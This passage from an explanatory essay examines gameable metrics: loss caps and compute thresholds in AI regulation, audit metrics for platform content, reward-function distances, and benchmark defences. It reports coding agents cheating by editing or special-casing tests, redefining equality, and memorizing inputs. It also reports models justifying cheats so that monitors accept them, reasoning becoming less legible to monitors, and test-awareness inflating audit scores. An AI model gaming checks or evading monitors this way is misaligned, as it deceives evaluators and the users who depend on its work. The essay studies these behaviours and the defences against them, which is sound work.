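In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model never outputs the letter Z, so it assigns zero probability to any text that contains one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity on that text is infinite, even though the model could be extremely capable.

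Milder versions are easy to construct. Suppose that at some point in a text the next token is *x* 80% of the time and *y* 20% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.50, using natural logarithms. If the developer flattens them to 60% and 40%, the loss rises to 0.59. *x* is still the more likely token, so anyone who always picks the most likely token gets the same text. An auditor with access to the probabilities could undo this change by sharpening them again, but undoing a choice made during training would be much harder.

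A developer gives up little by making such changes, because customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. Making a model look weak on a broad index of the finished model's abilities is harder on the developer, which must either sell a worse product or lie about the results. Kaplan thinks auditors are more likely to catch that lie.

### Where a cap would push effort

The third drawback is that a lab could respond to a cap on pretraining by applying far more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model. It could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap wouldn't count it.

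Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than what it replaces. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward of just one can teach a model to chase scores. Some recently reported incidents involved faulty environments. Kaplan also published misbehaviour scores from automated audits of four models that entered the later stages of training together, where lower is better:

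| Model, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and they don't test the case that matters most, a small model after extreme amounts of reinforcement learning.

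OpenAI has the opposite worry. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts this evidence and adds Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He replies that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring, so the greater danger is in limiting pretraining without limiting reinforcement learning. Neither lab's figures show whether monitors keep up with the models they monitor.

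Anthropic's counterproposal keeps pretraining loss as an early warning. It would also track general capability after all training, results from tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would test the strongest unreleased models, and both companies have committed to hosting such evaluators. Labs might also wait some days after training a new model before using it for research on AI capabilities.

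These measures are closer to what people fear than loss is, but most of them are harder to turn into a numerical limit. The share of research that AI performs has no agreed unit. The capability index depends on which benchmarks go into it, so a limit of, say, 190 would have to specify a fixed version of the index. Pachocki's number is easier to write into an agreement than Kaplan's set, but it is also easier to evade.

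### Counting operations instead

Existing laws rely on a different quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This count is comparable across companies because it doesn't depend on a tokenizer or test texts. A developer can also estimate it before training starts.

| Law | Threshold | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning |
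| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |

New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's law uses its threshold to define a "frontier model", and its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

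On 4 December Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that outsiders overestimate how much computation goes into Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above that figure, because better algorithms now contribute more than bigger runs.

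McCandlish's statement doesn't show which models fall outside the laws, because that depends on what the total includes. Kaplan says that labs still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning applied to the model counts under California's definition, and generating synthetic data counts under the EU's. Experiments that only help the developer find a better training method are harder to assign to any one model. So a lab can use a lot of computation to find an efficient method and then keep the final run under the threshold. Computation used after release, such as for long reasoning about a customer's question, doesn't count as training.

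Companies had begun making such shifts well before this debate, for commercial reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies turning from ever larger pretraining runs to reasoning training, which for a time gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* traces the same shift through o1, o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had reasons not to scale up the later stages of training on the larger model. Doing so requires testing, time and high-quality data, especially with a big new model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

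A compute threshold can therefore fail even when nobody is trying to avoid it, because the capability developers can reach with a fixed amount of computation grows. Suppose better methods let developers reach a given capability each year with a third of the computation needed the year before. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. At that rate of progress, the lower threshold would keep covering models as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models for about two years.

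Lawmakers expected to have to revise these numbers. The European Commission can amend the threshold in the EU's act, and the threshold is only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as the model's capabilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. California's definition has no such exception, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to it every year, starting by January 2027. A year is a long interval at the current pace. Between April and November 2026, the loss of Anthropic's best model fell by 0.025, from 0.250 to 0.225, compared with 0.016 in the whole year from February 2024.

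## How can a metric be repaired, and what does the repair cost?

A legislator can lower a threshold to offset some of the changes developers can make, but the metric stays just as easy to move. An evaluator can instead repair the metric by giving equivalent items the same score, removing irrelevant differences before comparing items, or making the easy change difficult.

### One score for the whole class

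Burnat and Davidson study the first approach for audits of online platforms. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, recommends that platforms collect safety metrics when they test recommender systems. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a detector scores each item from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and the audit averages the scores of the items the platform shows. A platform can lower that average by showing the same harmful video with a blander caption.

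To prevent this, the auditor first publishes which versions of an item count as equivalent. The auditor checks that two versions agree on the attributes that matter, then gets a rating of how confident people can be that they mean the same thing. The auditor links pairs rated above a chosen threshold, and all versions connected by a chain of links form one class. In an example built from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, one class contains four sentences expressing hatred of women with the verbs "hate", "despise", "detest" and "loathe".

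If version *v* gets a share *x*(*v*) of users' exposure and has the score *m*(*v*), the metric is

*M* = the sum of *x*(*v*) × *m*(*v*) over all versions.

*M* is manipulation invariant if it depends only on how much exposure each class gets. Direct scoring is not manipulation invariant if two versions in the same class have different scores. Moving all exposure from one version to the other changes *M* from the first score to the second, even though the class still gets 100% of the exposure.

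The repair gives every version the highest score found in its class. Burnat and Davidson prove that this is the smallest repair that gives each class a single score without lowering any version's score. Any such score must be at least as high as the highest original score in the class.

### A ceiling on harm

The repaired metric also limits how much harm a passing score can hide. Suppose that in each class either every version is harmful or none is. Take the highest score in each harmful class, and let α be the lowest of these maximums. If *H* is the share of exposure that goes to harmful versions, those versions contribute at least α*H* to the repaired metric, and the harmless ones contribute at least zero. So

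repaired *M* ≥ α*H*, and therefore *H* ≤ repaired *M* / α.

This holds for every mix of content, so the auditor doesn't need to know what the platform wants.

Burnat and Davidson tested the repair on an invented catalogue with four harmless items and three harmful classes. Each harmful class has an original version and a disguised one that scores much lower. The platform chooses the mix that is worth most to it while keeping the average score at or below 0.20.

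| How the audit scores a version | α | Guaranteed ceiling on harm | Harm in the platform's chosen mix | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| By the class mean | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 | 0.683 |
| By the class maximum | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 | 0.672 |

For the first two rows, α is the lowest score the method gives to any harmful version. The first ceiling is useless because harm can't exceed 1.

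With direct scoring, the platform shows only a disguised harmful item that scores 0.15. The class maximum raises that item's score to 0.95, so the platform can give it only 7.4% of exposure and fills the rest with a harmless item that scores 0.14. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, harm averaged 1.00 with direct scoring and 0.116 with the class maximum.

The table makes the maximum look better against the mean than it is, because harmful items score higher under the maximum, which makes the same budget of 0.20 stricter. In this catalogue, a budget of about 0.17 on the class mean would lead the platform to the same mix, with the same harm and value. The maximum does guarantee a lower ceiling for that mix, 0.235 against 0.36. It is also harder to influence, since a platform can lower the mean, but not the maximum, by getting more low-scoring versions admitted to a class.

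### When the classes are wrong

The ceiling is useful only if the detector recognizes at least one version in every harmful class. If the highest score in one class is 0.05, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 4. Stricter rules for linking versions can split a harmful class and leave part of it with no version the detector recognizes. In a six-version model, raising the required confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 split a harmful pair, and α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. Looser rules can let a chain of individually plausible links connect a harmful item to a harmless one.

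To allow for wrong labels, Burnat and Davidson add to the ceiling the share of exposure that goes to versions whose true harm differs from their class's label. A single harmful version in a class labelled harmless can raise this share to 1, because the platform can choose to show only that version. High average agreement between annotators therefore does not guarantee that the share is small.

Burnat and Davidson suggest limiting the probability of error for each version separately. With α at 0.90 and error probabilities of at most 18%, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 0.222 + 0.18, or about 0.40. But the ceiling applies only to average harm, and it assumes that the platform's choices don't depend on which labels are wrong. If a class labelled harmless has 20 versions, each with an independent 18% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one is harmful, and a platform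 that identifies it can exploit it.

Checking labels also takes an hour of labour for each class, if three people each judge 20 versions at one judgement a minute. Burnat and Davidson propose this procedure but haven't carried it out or tested a real platform. Their guarantee covers only versions in the published class, so a platform that finds a new way to express the same hatred outside that class is scored directly again.

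### Harmless items with one bad score

Burnat and Davidson's tests couldn't show how much taking the class maximum raises the scores of harmless content, because each harmless class had either one version or several with the same score. Suppose a detector gives 19 versions of a harmless news story a score of 0.05 and mistakenly gives the twentieth 0.90. Taking the maximum gives all 20 versions a score of 0.90. Larger classes are more likely to contain a false alarm. If each version has an independent 5% chance of one, a class of 20 has a 64% chance of at least one.

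The class mean is only about 0.09, which seems a more suitable score for the news story. But a harmful class could have exactly the same scores if the detector recognized only one of its 20 versions. No rule that uses only the scores can treat the first class leniently and the second strictly, so the auditor has to decide which mistake is worse.

### One form for every equivalent reward

An auditor can list four sentences but not every equivalent version of a reward function, because there are infinitely many potentials to add. Researchers can instead calculate a canonical form, one agreed representative for all equivalent versions, and compare rewards in that form.

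Comparing two reward functions by their raw values is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values a lot without changing how it ranks policies, and flipping the sign of a tiny reward reverses the ranking even though the values barely change. Training an agent on a learned reward and watching what it does is slow and can miss errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B still goes to A, so the error stays hidden until A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B.

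Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, present a family of distances between rewards, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. One of their canonical forms starts from any fixed policy. If *V*(*s*) is that policy's mean return from state *s*, each reward becomes

the mean of *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*s*′) over the possible next states *s*′.

The earlier parcel robot is an example, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 while it carries a parcel. In this version, the robot can also wait, for a reward of 0 before shaping, and the fixed policy is to wait forever.

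Under the original reward, waiting always returns 0, so *V* is 0 everywhere and the canonical form is the same as the original reward. Under the shaped reward, waiting with a parcel gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at every step, so *V* is −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1 while carrying and 0 otherwise. The canonical reward for picking up a parcel is then 0.9 − 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, and the canonical reward for delivering it is 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1.

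| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait without a parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait with a parcel | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

This works for any potential Φ because shaping lowers *V*(*s*) by Φ(*s*) under any fixed policy. Subtracting *V*(*s*) and adding γ*V*(*s*′) therefore removes exactly what the shaping added. Averaging over next states removes any redistribution of reward among an action's outcomes.

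The next step is to divide each canonical reward by its size, such as the square root of the sum of its squares, so that doubling every reward makes no difference. Half the straight-line distance between the results runs from 0, for rewards that rank policies in the same order, to 1, for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5 as the distance between unrelated rewards, which it describes as perpendicular. But perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so the figure should be half of that, or about 0.71.

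### What the distances guarantee

Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove limits on the damage when it isn't zero. Suppose an agent changes policy without lowering its proxy return. Its true return then falls by at most

*U* × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

where *U* depends on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the two rewards. There is also a lower limit of the same form, with a smaller constant, that some such change of policy reaches. A small distance is thus both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. These limits add to the impossibility theorem by showing how the possible damage grows as a proxy moves away from the true reward.

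Gleave and colleagues' earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), doesn't use the environment's probabilities. Its canonical form is

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + the mean of [γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)],

where the researcher chooses how to draw the states *S* and *S*′ and the action *A*. Raising the potential of *s* lowers the first term and raises −*R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) by the same amount, so shaping cancels here too. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards.

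EPIC draws the two states of a move independently, so it can include moves that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward can be inaccurate on these moves because it wasn't trained on them. Skalse and colleagues note that EPIC's limit on losses depends on the size of the rewards rather than the gap between the best and worst returns. If the rewards are large but the gap is small, an agent may lose everything it could have gained and still be within the limit.

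EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, because it doesn't remove redistribution among outcomes. Skalse and colleagues consider this a defect. But such rewards can rank policies differently when the probabilities change, as in the wet-road example, so a designer who expects a different environment might want to know that the rewards differ. STARC can also detect this if the designer can sample from the new environment.

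Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. Their distance correlated at 0.856 with the return lost by optimizing the wrong reward, against 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, their estimates ranked five rewards correctly, but the estimated distances were far off. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. Estimates this inaccurate can be used to rank candidate rewards, but not to certify that one is safe.

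Estimates of the distance between two rewards can also miss a state that an agent will find. Gleave and colleagues built a maze reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one hard-to-reach place, where it was higher than at the goal. On data from random exploration, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the distances for two learned rewards that produced good agents. But agents trained on Mirage had a mean return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Mixing in data from an expert, who could get round the maze's wall, raised the estimated distance to 0.397.

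Canonical forms also discard scale and shaping, which can still affect how fast an agent learns and what model training produces.

### Keeping the tests out of reach

When a coding agent can read and edit its tests, the evaluator can remove that access. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the effect of doing this, using tests changed to contradict the task description. The researchers told models to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had broken the instructions. GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on one set of these tasks, which was based on SWE-bench.

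| Access to the tests | Passing the impossible tests | Scores on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Frequent | High |
| Read only | Lower, mainly for models that had edited tests | High |
| None | Near zero | Lower |

Making the tests read-only worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing them. But models could still write code that recognized a particular test, or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeded. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all cheating, but it also worsened results on the solvable tasks. Models can't aim for a wrong answer they haven't seen, so the near-zero cheating rate isn't evidence that they would refuse to if they could see it.

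Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss on ordinary tasks. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

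### Holding some tests back

An evaluator can also show the agent some tests and keep others for the final score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-back tests check whether the features work together, as the task description requires.

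Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points. Gaps reached 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap a measure of reward hacking, but an honest agent may also produce it by building features that don't work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which would fit either explanation. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to show reward hacking. The hidden tests still give a better estimate of whether the program works, whatever the agent was trying to do.

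In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked how well hidden tests identify cheating. They hid 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, and reviewed suspicious solutions by hand. On 145 clearly specified problems, three coding agents produced nine solutions between them that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts with faults such as a missed edge case. The hidden tests also missed three of the six Claude Code solutions that used rules of thumb to pass every visible test without solving the general problem.

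A language model that read the code did better. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on these problems and missed no cheating that Gabor and colleagues know of, so the hidden tests added little. But the data used to compare judges contained only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. On Zhong and colleagues' more complex SWE-bench tasks, AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. Some models had justified their code as keeping compatibility with older versions, and a monitor accepted that explanation.

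### Drawing new questions

Hidden tests lose their value once they leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark contamination has worsened sharply and now reaches base models, which have had only pretraining. Altering known questions helps only for a while if the altered set is fixed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that such a set can also enter training data.

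Evaluators can avoid this by generating new questions for each test. *LPDS* (2026) describes templates that keep a problem's logic but change its wording and numbers, which can reveal scores inflated by memorization. *BeyondBench* (2025) draws from so many possible problems that it estimates the chance of an exact repeat in a training set of practical size at below one in a thousand. A model can still learn a general method from similar problems, but the test is meant to measure that ability. Neither the templates nor the estimate shows how much gaming falls in practice. The approach also suits puzzles and arithmetic better than essays, because no program can generate the right answer to an essay question.

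A platform's auditor could also randomize, by scoring a version drawn at random from the item's class instead of the version that users saw. The platform's choice of version would then not matter, and the average score would be the class mean. Scoring a single draw takes less computation than finding the maximum, which requires scoring every version, but it adds noise. For a class with two versions that score 0.95 and 0.15, a single draw is always 0.40 away from the mean of 0.55, and averaging about 100 draws reduces the typical error to 0.04.

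### Changes that nobody listed

Most of these repairs depend on someone anticipating the change. Zhong and colleagues' read-only tests stopped models from editing the tests but not from special-casing them. BenchJack found new attacks on most benchmarks after a first round of patches. A penalty on length led one model to express more confidence instead. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that reason about hidden tests and graders while deciding what to submit. It also describes one that searched for a bug report's exact wording, which could lead it to the published fix.

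STARC's canonical form is an exception, because its list of changes to ignore is provably complete. In a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution among outcomes. No comparable theorem covers paraphrases of a hateful sentence or ways to pass a test. But the theorem about rewards concerns changes that a designer makes. It lets the designer measure how far a proxy is from the true reward, if the true reward or a good stand-in is available, but it does not stop an agent from exploiting the difference.

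Repairs that only make a change harder can also fail when the stakes rise, as in the exam example. Giving every version in a class the same score avoids this problem within the class, because switching between versions gains nothing however high the stakes are. In exchange, the auditor has to handle false alarms and check labels, even when no platform is trying to cheat.
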